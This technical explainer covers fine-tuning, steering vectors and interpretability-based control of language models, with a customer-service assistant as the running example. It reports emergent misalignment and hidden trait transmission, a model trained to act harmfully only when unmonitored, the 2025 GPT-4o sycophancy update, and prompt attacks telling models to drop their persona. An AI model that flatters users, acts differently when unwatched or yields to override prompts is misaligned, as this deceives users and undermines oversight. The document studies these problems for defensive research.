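OpenAI has almost finished withdrawing from self-serve fine-tuning. On July 2, 2026, it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, and shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, so a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned just before the deadline would run for little more than a week. OpenAI announced the shutdown on October 14, 2026, three months ahead instead of the usual six.

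Google still offers fine-tuning, but new models don't always support it before the old ones shut down. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* describes a customer who had a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production, due to shut down on June 17, 2026, and could not yet fine-tune any successor. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) reported that by June 14 Google's documentation listed Gemini 3.5 Flash as tunable. Google has since nearly caught up, but the only Claude model Amazon offers for fine-tuning is still an old one. An operator who wants to choose when to replace a trained model needs an open model that she can run herself.

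### Damage to other abilities

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks the examples don't cover, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve every task, and the loss on the shop's conversations doesn't measure any decline in arithmetic. Ostermann and colleagues list forgetting among the main risks of full fine-tuning. LoRA limits how much the weights can change, but it doesn't eliminate the risk.

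Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of ability outside a deliberately malicious persona, but their own scores show some clear losses. For two benevolent personas, they compared three trained models with the originals on five benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on all five with both personas, though mostly by small amounts. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell from 54.7% to about 47.5%, far outside the margin of error. Its score on a test of common sense rose from 59.5% to about 70%, so an average over the benchmarks would have hidden both changes.

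### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes expressing a willingness to harm people. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the well-known 20% misalignment rate comes from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

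The apparent intent behind the examples seems to matter more than the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, and that most of the effect disappeared when the prompts presented the same insecure code as teaching material. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect with other kinds of data and with reinforcement learning, and traced it to internal features that correspond to malicious personas. Fine-tuning appears to strengthen a persona that the model could already adopt.

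In the largest replication, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (by 3.1 and 4.4 points) and Qwen3-235B (by 1.0 and 1.2) scored significantly worse after insecure training in both of two runs. GPT-4o showed the effect too. All three probably have at least 200 billion parameters, so tests on a small model may be a poor guide to the large ones that most operators rent.

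The form of the data also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text linked to the malicious features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably misalign models, but training on artificial requests and replies with the same content did. A shop's chat logs also consist of requests and replies, so if some of its "best" replies mislead customers about their right to return goods, an assistant trained on them might become misaligned in other ways too. None of these studies tested that case, but the possibility is a good reason to read the examples before training.

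Reading the training examples isn't always enough to vet them if a model wrote them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers and discarded any with a sinister association, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, so an operator who generates examples should also test the model that writes them.

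### Ways to prevent it

The simplest defence is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein checked saved checkpoints for the seven runs in which an open model became misaligned. In five of those runs, they found a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. A test of 720 completions can miss a small effect, so these checkpoints may still be slightly misaligned. OpenAI's service did not give customers the checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the default.

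Other defences change what the model learns from. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several, including a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to stop training from strengthening a chosen set of internal features. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model doesn't learn to show it unprompted. The percentages below come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

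| Defence | Reported result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Avoided significant misalignment in 5 of 7 runs and kept at least 90% of the task | Needs checkpoints; failed on harmful medical advice |
| Lower learning rate | 76.5% less misalignment in GPT-4o; 97.7% of the task kept | Some misalignment remained; one setting tested |
| Mixing in selected safety examples | Judged the best of the defences in the 2025 comparison | Training cost rises with the number of examples |
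| Penalty for departing from the original model | About 95% less misalignment | May hold back learning on unusual tasks |
| Blocking internal features | Up to 95% less misalignment across six kinds of data | Needs open weights; misalignment returned with prolonged training |
| Inoculation prompting | Reduced misalignment from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1 mini | Targeted prompts could bring it back |

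Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is preventable, but their medical test is a reason for caution. When they trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and no checkpoint had learned 90% of the task and still behaved normally. The task was harmful, so the models may have been unable to learn it without becoming misaligned. For an operator with honest examples, the risk is probably small, and repair may take little data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples.

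### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training can also go wrong at a company with far more testing staff than the shop has. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cause. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term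 feedback.

The update scored well on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, which the training had just rewarded. The shop would run the same risk if it trained on customer ratings, since customers surely prefer a promised refund to a referral.

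By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was faster, even though OpenAI still had the previous weights. The shop should keep a system prompt ready for the same purpose.

### Customers can still argue with a trained model

One argument for training is that it saves computation. If the shop removes 500 tokens of style instructions from its system prompt, its model has 500 million fewer tokens to process each day, though caching already avoids much of that work. The other argument is that customers can't use prompts to override behaviour that is trained into the weights.

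The LoRA formula shows why this can't be strictly true. The correction adds BAx to the computation, and x depends on the whole conversation so far. The customer's words can't change B or A, but they do change x and everything that later layers compute from it. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much protection training gives.

Maiya and colleagues tested how well personas hold up by giving models eight instructions to drop the role, such as a request to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. They then used a classifier to identify the intended persona from the reply. Models given a persona through a system prompt often went back to acting as the usual helpful assistant, while trained personas held up best on average. In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in its default manner and the trained model continued. That single reply was enough to pull some models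 partly back to their old manner. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no errors, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models with preference training only, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models trained with the full procedure.

In a harsher test, Castillo and colleagues made small open models bring up a given topic, through either an instruction or a LoRA. Another language model then had up to eight attempts to find text that would suppress the topic when added to the user's request. Instructions kept 26% and 19% of their topic score on two models, and LoRA kept 54% to 70% across three. These figures overstate how well both methods held up, because replies score about 0.3 out of 2 with no control. Once that baseline is subtracted, instructions lost almost all of their effect, and LoRA kept between a third and three-fifths.

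The comparison is somewhat unfair to system prompts, because Castillo and colleagues put the instruction in the user's message, where models give it less priority. The models were also small, with about 3 billion parameters in that study and at most 8 billion in the one by Maiya and colleagues. Training and instructions can work together. When Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to follow such instructions, it kept 85% of its score under the same search, although a stronger attacker that learned from its failures still succeeded on 21 of 47 topics.

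Both studies tested whether a model keeps to a style or topic, not whether it obeys a ban. The evidence supports training for the shop's tone if a prompt proves too weak, since few customers will try hard to make the assistant chatty. Customers do have a reason to keep pushing for refunds, so the shop still needs the fixed message and the output check for those.

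## Build a steering vector from contrasting examples

A steering vector changes neither the prompt nor the weights, but building one takes suitable examples and a good choice of layer and strength.

### The procedure

1. Write contrast pairs. For tone, a pair could be one customer question with a formal and a casual reply.
2. Run every text through the model and record the residual stream at one layer, often near the middle. Some engineers record only the last token of the prompt, while others average over all the tokens of the reply.
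3. Average the recorded vectors of each set, and subtract the casual average from the formal one. The result is the steering vector v, and engineers call this method difference of means.
4. Try several layers and strengths on questions that are not among the examples.
5. During generation, add the vector at the chosen layer for every new token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream before the change, h′ is the same vector afterwards, and α is the steering strength.

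Suppose that the residual stream had only two numbers, and that the first rose with formality and the second with the length of the reply. (In a real model there are thousands, and single numbers rarely have such clear meanings.) Two formal replies give (4, 2) and (6, 0), and the casual replies to the same questions give (2, 4) and (2, 2). The averages are (5, 1) and (2, 3), so

v = (5, 1) − (2, 3) = (3, −2)

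While the model answers a new customer, one token has h = (2, 4). A strength of 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 3), and a strength of 1 moves it to (5, 2), which is as formal as the average formal example. A strength of 2 gives (8, 0), which is more formal than any example. Later layers may rarely have received such values in training, and the text can become incoherent.

The −2 in the vector arises because the formal examples happened to be shorter, so steering towards formality also shortens the replies. Pairing examples of equal length would have avoided this. Engineers often divide v by its magnitude, here √13 or about 3.6, so that α measures how far the activations move.

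In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compare methods at equal fluency. They adjust each method's strength until a judge model rates the coherence of the replies at a set level, such as 80 out of 100, and then measure how strongly the behaviour shows. An operator can similarly decide how much fluency she is willing to lose and use the strongest setting within that limit.

The steering strength needed varies from request to request. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, steered a model with 8 billion parameters towards refusing harmless requests. To make the model refuse a typical request, they needed a strength of 1 in one set of requests that only sound dangerous, 3 in another such set, and 5 for ordinary requests.

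### Vectors learned by gradient descent

Subtracting two averages involves no check on what the vector does to the output. An engineer can instead learn the vector by gradient descent. She freezes the weights, adds an adjustable vector z at the chosen layer, and changes z step by step to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, with αz added)

This is the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning, but training changes only the numbers in z. For a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, z has 4,096 trainable numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA on a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 65,536.

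Learned vectors usually steer better than difference-of-means vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods on AxBench, a benchmark that tests hundreds of concepts, with 72 training examples for each. A judge rates every reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for relevance. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. On a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, difference of means scored 0.18 and a learned vector 0.50. On the 9-billion version, the scores were 0.32 and 0.63. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher than both methods, with 0.73 on the smaller model and 1.08 on the larger one.

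### A gate that imitates a prompt

To find out why prompts did better, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes the activations. They took a reply that a model had written under an instruction, such as to flatter the user, and ran it through the model with and without that instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations is the instruction's effect on each token. This effect was strong on some tokens and close to zero on others, whereas an ordinary steering vector shifts the activations equally at every token.

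They therefore added a gate, which sets the strength for each token from that token's own activations:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Training finds the vector w and the number b together with z. In the two-number model, suppose w = (1, −1) and b = −1. For a token at (2, 4), w · h + b is −3, so the gate stays shut and nothing changes. For a token at (4, 1), w · h + b is 2, so the software adds 2αz. The design resembles attention, with w acting as an instruction's key.

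The gate's training data come from prompting. For each personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte paired each of 20 questions with each of five instructions to show the trait, and sampled ten replies to each pair, 1,000 in all. Judges then removed replies that were incoherent or lacked the trait. Because the gate is trained only on cases where the prompt worked, it can be more effective than the prompt.

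They trained some gates and vectors to make the replies more probable, and others to reproduce the activations that the prompt had caused. Training to reproduce activations worked better for personality traits. The table gives average scores for three traits, with each method's strength set so that its replies were as coherent as prompted ones. All the vectors and gates in the table, except difference of means, were trained to reproduce the prompt's activations.

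| Control | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Learned vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Learned vector with gate, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Learned vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Learned vectors with gates, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The gate helps considerably when steering at a single layer, but steering at every layer helps more, and adding the gate then makes little difference. The traits tested were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, so the scores may not apply to steering toward a formal tone.

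Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. On the small model Phi-3-mini, 11.9% of replies met the required format without any control, and 11.6% did with a learned vector at one layer. A gated vector reached 62.8%, and a prompt reached 72.5%. The comparison disadvantages the plain vector because Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the strength at 1 for both vectors. Neither vector could fully match the prompt, because some instructions contain a value, such as the number of sections, that one vector per type of instruction can't express.

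The prompt and the gated vector together reached 89.8%, but coherence fell to 82.2, from 84.6 with the prompt alone. The shop can therefore keep the request for a formal tone in its system prompt and add a vector if the prompt proves too weak.

### Which examples work

Researchers sometimes write both replies in each pair by hand. They can also have the target model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, which quickly yields hundreds of pairs in the model's own style. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues record the activations for the same input with and without an instruction, so the two texts differ only in that instruction.

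An operator can check a set of contrasting pairs before steering the model. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works better when the differences within the pairs point the same way and when the positive and negative activations are well separated. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of agreement between two vectors, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

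In the two-number model, the differences within the two pairs are (2, −2) and (4, −2), with a cosine similarity of 0.95. Two other pairs, with differences of (3, 2) and (3, −6), would also average to (3, −2), but their similarity is −0.12. Both sets produce the same steering vector, so the differences must be compared separately to see that the second set has no common direction. The shop's refund pairs could easily fail this check, because their incidental differences vary from one pair to the next. Even good pairs don't guarantee a consistent effect. Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that the same vector can work on some inputs and backfire on others.

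The pairs should also show the behaviour rather than describe it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built vectors in nine ways for four open models and applied each one while the model filled in questionnaires and while it performed tasks that involved risk. The directions that controlled the models' reported appetite for risk were largely separate from those that controlled what they did. A vector built from statements such as "I am a formal assistant" might therefore change how the shop's assistant describes itself but leave its replies as chatty as before.

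### Examples from the model's own training

Bodin and colleagues propose taking the contrasting examples from the data that developers used to fine-tune the model, since those data shaped the behaviour. They tested the idea on refusals with Tülu 3 8B, an open model with published training data. They used seven datasets, three of which came from that training data. From each dataset they drew 128 refusals and 128 compliant replies, computed the difference of means at layer 16 and tried a range of strengths in both directions. They measured steerability, the share of prompts on which at least one strength changed the model's decision, averaged over changes towards refusal and towards compliance.

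| Dataset | In Tülu's training data | Steerability, Tülu 3 8B | Steerability, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot, rows used in training | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

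On Tülu, the model's own training data averaged 0.957 and the outside datasets averaged 0.891. Most of that gap comes from one poor dataset, Do-Not-Answer, without which the outside average rises to 0.945. The CoCoNot rows that Tülu's developers left out worked as well as those they used. The advantage of Tülu's training data was even larger on the Llama model, whose developers are not known to have used any of these datasets. The three training datasets may contain clearer examples of refusal and compliance.

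Most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues ranked examples by how likely it was that they were in the model's training data, and built vectors from the top 256. On Tülu, these vectors scored 0.974 to 0.979, against an average of 0.966 for random draws of the same size. On Llama, where the pool of examples probably contained no training data, they scored 0.489 to 0.885, against 0.943 for random draws. An operator who doesn't know what data a model was trained on does better to skip the ranking.

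The same experiment suggests that a few hundred examples are enough to build a refusal vector. Vectors built from 256 randomly chosen examples scored within 0.01 of those built from the whole pool on both models. Steerability is a generous measure because it uses the best strength for each prompt, while an operator normally has to set one strength for all traffic.

### Vectors from a single example

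Gradient descent can produce a steering vector from one example. The engineer picks a prompt and a target sentence, then adjusts the vector until the model is very likely, or very unlikely, to reply with that sentence. This helps when the unwanted behaviour is too rare for engineers to collect contrasting pairs.

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tests steering vectors on a model that researchers had trained to choose harmful options only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector came from a single prompt on which the model normally chose the harmless option. Adding the vector made the model choose the harmful option on 93.4% of such prompts, and subtracting it made the model choose the harmless option on 83.4% of the prompts that normally led to a harmful choice. In an earlier attempt with contrast pairs, both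 adding and subtracting the vector had led to harmful choices.

These figures are for the best of several vectors, and the results varied widely depending on the example used. Testing each vector on a few more prompts seems to identify the good ones.

Steering against a single sentence can suppress that sentence without changing the underlying behavior. In another experiment, researchers started a small Gemma model's reply with a false statement, and the model often continued with "Just kidding!" and corrected itself. Steering removed that phrase from every reply, but the model still switched to the correct facts, now without warning. A vector that makes "I will refund you" unlikely could likewise leave the assistant promising refunds in other words.

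### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model

A widely read demonstration in November 2026 turned out to be steering under another name. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at maths without gradient descent. Qwen tends to repeat the same lines of reasoning, and on 93% of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without an answer. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

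Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can read and write weights directly. A day later, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra had repaired Qwen by writing and running Python programs, rather than working from the raw weights alone.

The published logs allowed Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, to reconstruct the steps. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that loops. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the residual stream over each group and subtracted, which gave a direction u for looping. It then edited the last weight matrix W in two of the layers. That matrix turns a vector a of activations inside the layer into the output Wa, which the layer adds to the residual stream. If the edit covers the whole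 matrix, the new output is

W′a = Wa − α(u · Wa)u

The term u · Wa is the amount by which the layer would push the model towards looping. With α = 1 the edit cancels that push, and with α = 6 it reverses the push and makes it five times as large. On practice problems, cancelling the push in both layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while the same kind of edit along a random direction raised it to only 12.5%. The final version used α = 6 on the 64 columns of each matrix that contributed most to looping, and reached 55% accuracy.

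This is the formula h′ = h + αv with a strength that changes from token to token, much like the gate in the previous method. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, drew the same conclusion and improved the edit by training the part that sets the strength. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used gradient descent to train a tiny fraction of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers. Fifty examples were enough, and Syed found that adding three constant vectors to the original model worked as well as one such edit.

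In the logs, finding the direction took Astra 15 minutes, while deciding which columns to change and how strongly took about eight hours. Barry replaced that search with an optimisation that runs in a couple of minutes and changes an eighth as many weights.

Findings differ on how much Astra's choice of examples mattered. Wang, Hsu and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts worked substantially better than Qwen's real reasoning. When Barry took the direction from real reasoning, the score on MATH-500 fell only from 51.7% to 47.8%, perhaps because his optimisation reset the strengths for each direction. Invented pairs have the advantage that they can differ only in repetition, while real passages also differ in topic and length.

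The edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the original model already scores 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra raised the maths score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The edit also helped little when the token limit was low. At 4,096 tokens, Syed measured 6.7% for Astra's edit and 39.5% for his own. Astra's edit was ahead at 32,768 tokens, 52.1% to about 46%.

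### Is a concept a direction?

All these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and that distance along that direction expresses the concept's intensity. If so, doubling the strength of a formality vector should make replies more formal, and adding a brevity vector should make them both formal and brief. The success of steering supports this hypothesis, and so does the fact that a random direction did not stop Qwen's loops.

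Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed two counterexamples in ordinary language models. First, he used gradient descent to find a single direction that steers for any of four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the steering strength. Second, he found two vectors that each steer for a different task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

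This is possible because the layers after the steered layer are not linear. Adding the vector moves the activations in a straight line, but later layers rescale them and contain units that activate only above a threshold. In the two-number model, those layers may not treat (8, 0) as a more formal version of (5, 2).

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because he optimised them to behave strangely and gradient descent can find a vector for almost anything when it has thousands of numbers to adjust. A difference of means, by contrast, comes from texts that show the concept. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call such averages more natural, since the average of many points in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and vectors learned by gradient descent steer better and degrade the text less. He invites critics to define "natural" precisely enough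 to exclude his counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

Hewitt's reply is strongest for learned vectors, because they come from the same kind of optimisation as his counterexamples. The objection still partly holds for differences of means, because Hewitt shows that strange directions exist but not that an engineer who averages formal and casual replies is likely to find one. He also grants that some directions may be truly linear.

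In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested the hypothesis on vectors that weren't designed as counterexamples. He built vectors for 950 concepts with four methods and checked whether each could be broken down into the sparse-autoencoder features for the same concept. The right features were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than by chance. The autoencoders may partly explain this result, because two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points don't learn the same features.

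A vector can thus work well without representing the concept it is named after, and a good result at one strength is only weak evidence that the vector will work at another. If the shop raises the strength of its formality vector from 1 to 1.5, or adds a second vector for brevity, it needs to test the new setting as it would test a new control.

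## Find a control inside the model without labelled examples

Contrast pairs are easy to write for tone but hard to write for refund promises. Several methods don't need them. The engineer starts from a short description, such as "formal tone", and looks for a matching direction inside the model. She doesn't have to write examples, but someone has to pay for the analysis that makes the search possible, and she has to check whether the direction does what its name suggests.

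### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder represents the residual stream h as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. One half of the network, the encoder, turns h into feature values zᵢ, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from them:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. Training reduces

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero zᵢ)

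The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The calculation uses no labels.

Suppose again that the residual stream has only two numbers, and that an autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b at zero. It could represent the vector (3, 4) as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Training favours the second version because it needs only one feature. If vectors like (3, 4) occur mainly in texts about baseball, the third feature has become a baseball feature without anyone specifying it in advance.

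Names come afterwards. Software collects the passages on which each feature is most active, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. The engineer searches these descriptions, picks a feature f and holds its value at a chosen number α while the model writes, which engineers call clamping. She leaves everything else in h alone, including whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so the result is

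h′ = h + (α − z_f) d_f

Clamping is ordinary steering, except that it adds less when the feature is already active. In the example, clamping the first feature at 4 moves (3, 4) to (7, 4). If that feature had already been at 3, the same setting would have added only 1.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) extended the method from a one-layer toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model. Clamping one of Sonnet's features to a high value made the model claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

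The main expense is training the autoencoder. One with 131,000 features for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, has about 940 million weights, a tenth as many as the model. Once it is trained, engineers can search it for any number of behaviours. Google has published a full set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, called Gemma Scope. Operators whose model has no public autoencoder must train one, and may have to train another when they change models.

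### AxBench

AxBench, the benchmark on which learned vectors beat differences of means, is best known for its verdict on autoencoders. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) published it in January 2025. They took 500 concepts from the machine-written descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. Two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, then answered everyday instructions while each method pushed them towards the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, from 0 to 2, for concept (c), relevance (r) and fluency (f),

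S = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

and it is 0 if any rating is 0.

Suppose a customer asks when her parcel will arrive. The steered reply is perfectly formal (c = 2) and fluent (f = 2), but only makes general remarks about delivery times (r = 1). Then S = 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, slightly less than the ordinary mean of 1.67. If the reply ignored her question altogether, S would be 0, while the ordinary mean would still be 1.33.

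AxBench combines each reply's ratings into one score before averaging across replies, which makes the test harsher than it looks. A control meant to make replies formal might leave half of them informal and make the other half formal but irrelevant. Its average ratings would be 1 for formality, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, but its overall score would be 0 because every reply failed on either formality or relevance.

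| Control | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Prompting performed best on both models. Autoencoder features ranked below even the difference of means, which takes almost no compute once the examples exist.

The features were also poor at recognising the concepts they were named after. Wu and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a text containing the concept above one without it, where guessing would give 0.5. Difference of means averaged 0.94 and autoencoder features 0.70, which suggests that many of the features' descriptions were wrong. When the researchers used labelled examples to pick the feature that best recognised each concept, recognition rose to about 0.92 but steering did not improve. So a feature can be good at detecting a concept and still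 be poor at producing it.

### Better features, chosen with labels

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had been unfair to autoencoders. They kept the Gemma Scope features for the 9-billion-parameter model but replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts.

For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active. If the share passed a threshold, they predicted that the post belonged to a topic. They scored each pair of feature and tag by how well these predictions matched the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output. From the rest, they kept the 50 best pairs in each of 11 forums, such as law, cooking and sports. They also set the strength separately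 for each feature, using repeated splits of 20 instructions. AxBench had used five instructions to choose the strength and five to test it.

On several forums, the chosen features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, or roughly three times what AxBench had reported for autoencoders. Prompting still did better, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so the features now produced the right topic and lost points on relevance or fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

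The rebuttal is convincing about the descriptions, because Jørgensen and Hansen got scores roughly as low as AxBench's when they tested 100 random features with their official descriptions. It is less convincing about LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's 500 concepts, while the new feature scores come from tags such as "baseball". Prompting also scored clearly higher on the tags than on the concepts, probably because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might well have done the same if Jørgensen and Hansen had retrained it on the tags.

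Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and had to use some feature for each one, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched all features and all tags for the pairs that matched best. Their search shows that some features are good controls, but an operator starts with a behaviour in mind and can't swap it for one that the autoencoder happens to represent well.

The autoencoder learned its directions without labels, but choosing among them took thousands of tagged posts, with at least 50 for every topic. AxBench's supervised methods used only slightly more, 72 examples of each concept. An operator who has 50 labelled examples could instead fit a steering vector to them directly. No extra labelling is needed when users have already tagged their posts, and one pass over a forum tests every feature against every tag. The method also requires generating 20,000 replies for one forum and one layer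 (20 strengths × 20 instructions × 50 pairs).

The shop probably has such labels, since its staff sort customer messages by subject. They would lead the engineer to a feature for refunds as a topic, but no label distinguishes explaining a refund from promising one. Lowering that feature might stop the assistant from explaining the refund policy, which the shop wants it to keep doing.

### Single neurons

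The second half of each layer already contains hundreds of thousands of ready-made directions across the model. It consists of neurons, small units that each do one calculation on a token's vector and add the result to the residual stream. In most current models, a neuron's contribution is

a · w, with a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

The vectors g, u and w are fixed weights. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so g · h works as a gate. When the gate is open, the neuron adds w in proportion to u · h, or subtracts it if u · h is negative. Engineers say the neuron fires when a is far from zero. The neuron closely resembles the gated steering vector that Heyman and Vandeputte trained. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly treat a neuron as a steering vector with a gate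 that depends on context. To use the neuron as a control, an engineer ignores the gate and adds a multiple of w directly.

For years most researchers thought neurons useless for this purpose, because the same neuron often fires on unrelated texts. This was a major reason for building autoencoders. Opinion shifted in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description of a model's computation in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used software agents to study the neurons of an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and write short descriptions of them. A judge model given only a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The test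 was fairly easy, because the comparison was with random text, which rarely comes close to the neuron's subject.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, examines what neurons write as well as what makes them fire. In one example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about password cracking and on a question about the Gospels. It adds the word "John" both times, once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron produces this effect by subtracting w, so an engineer who added w would push the model the wrong way. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

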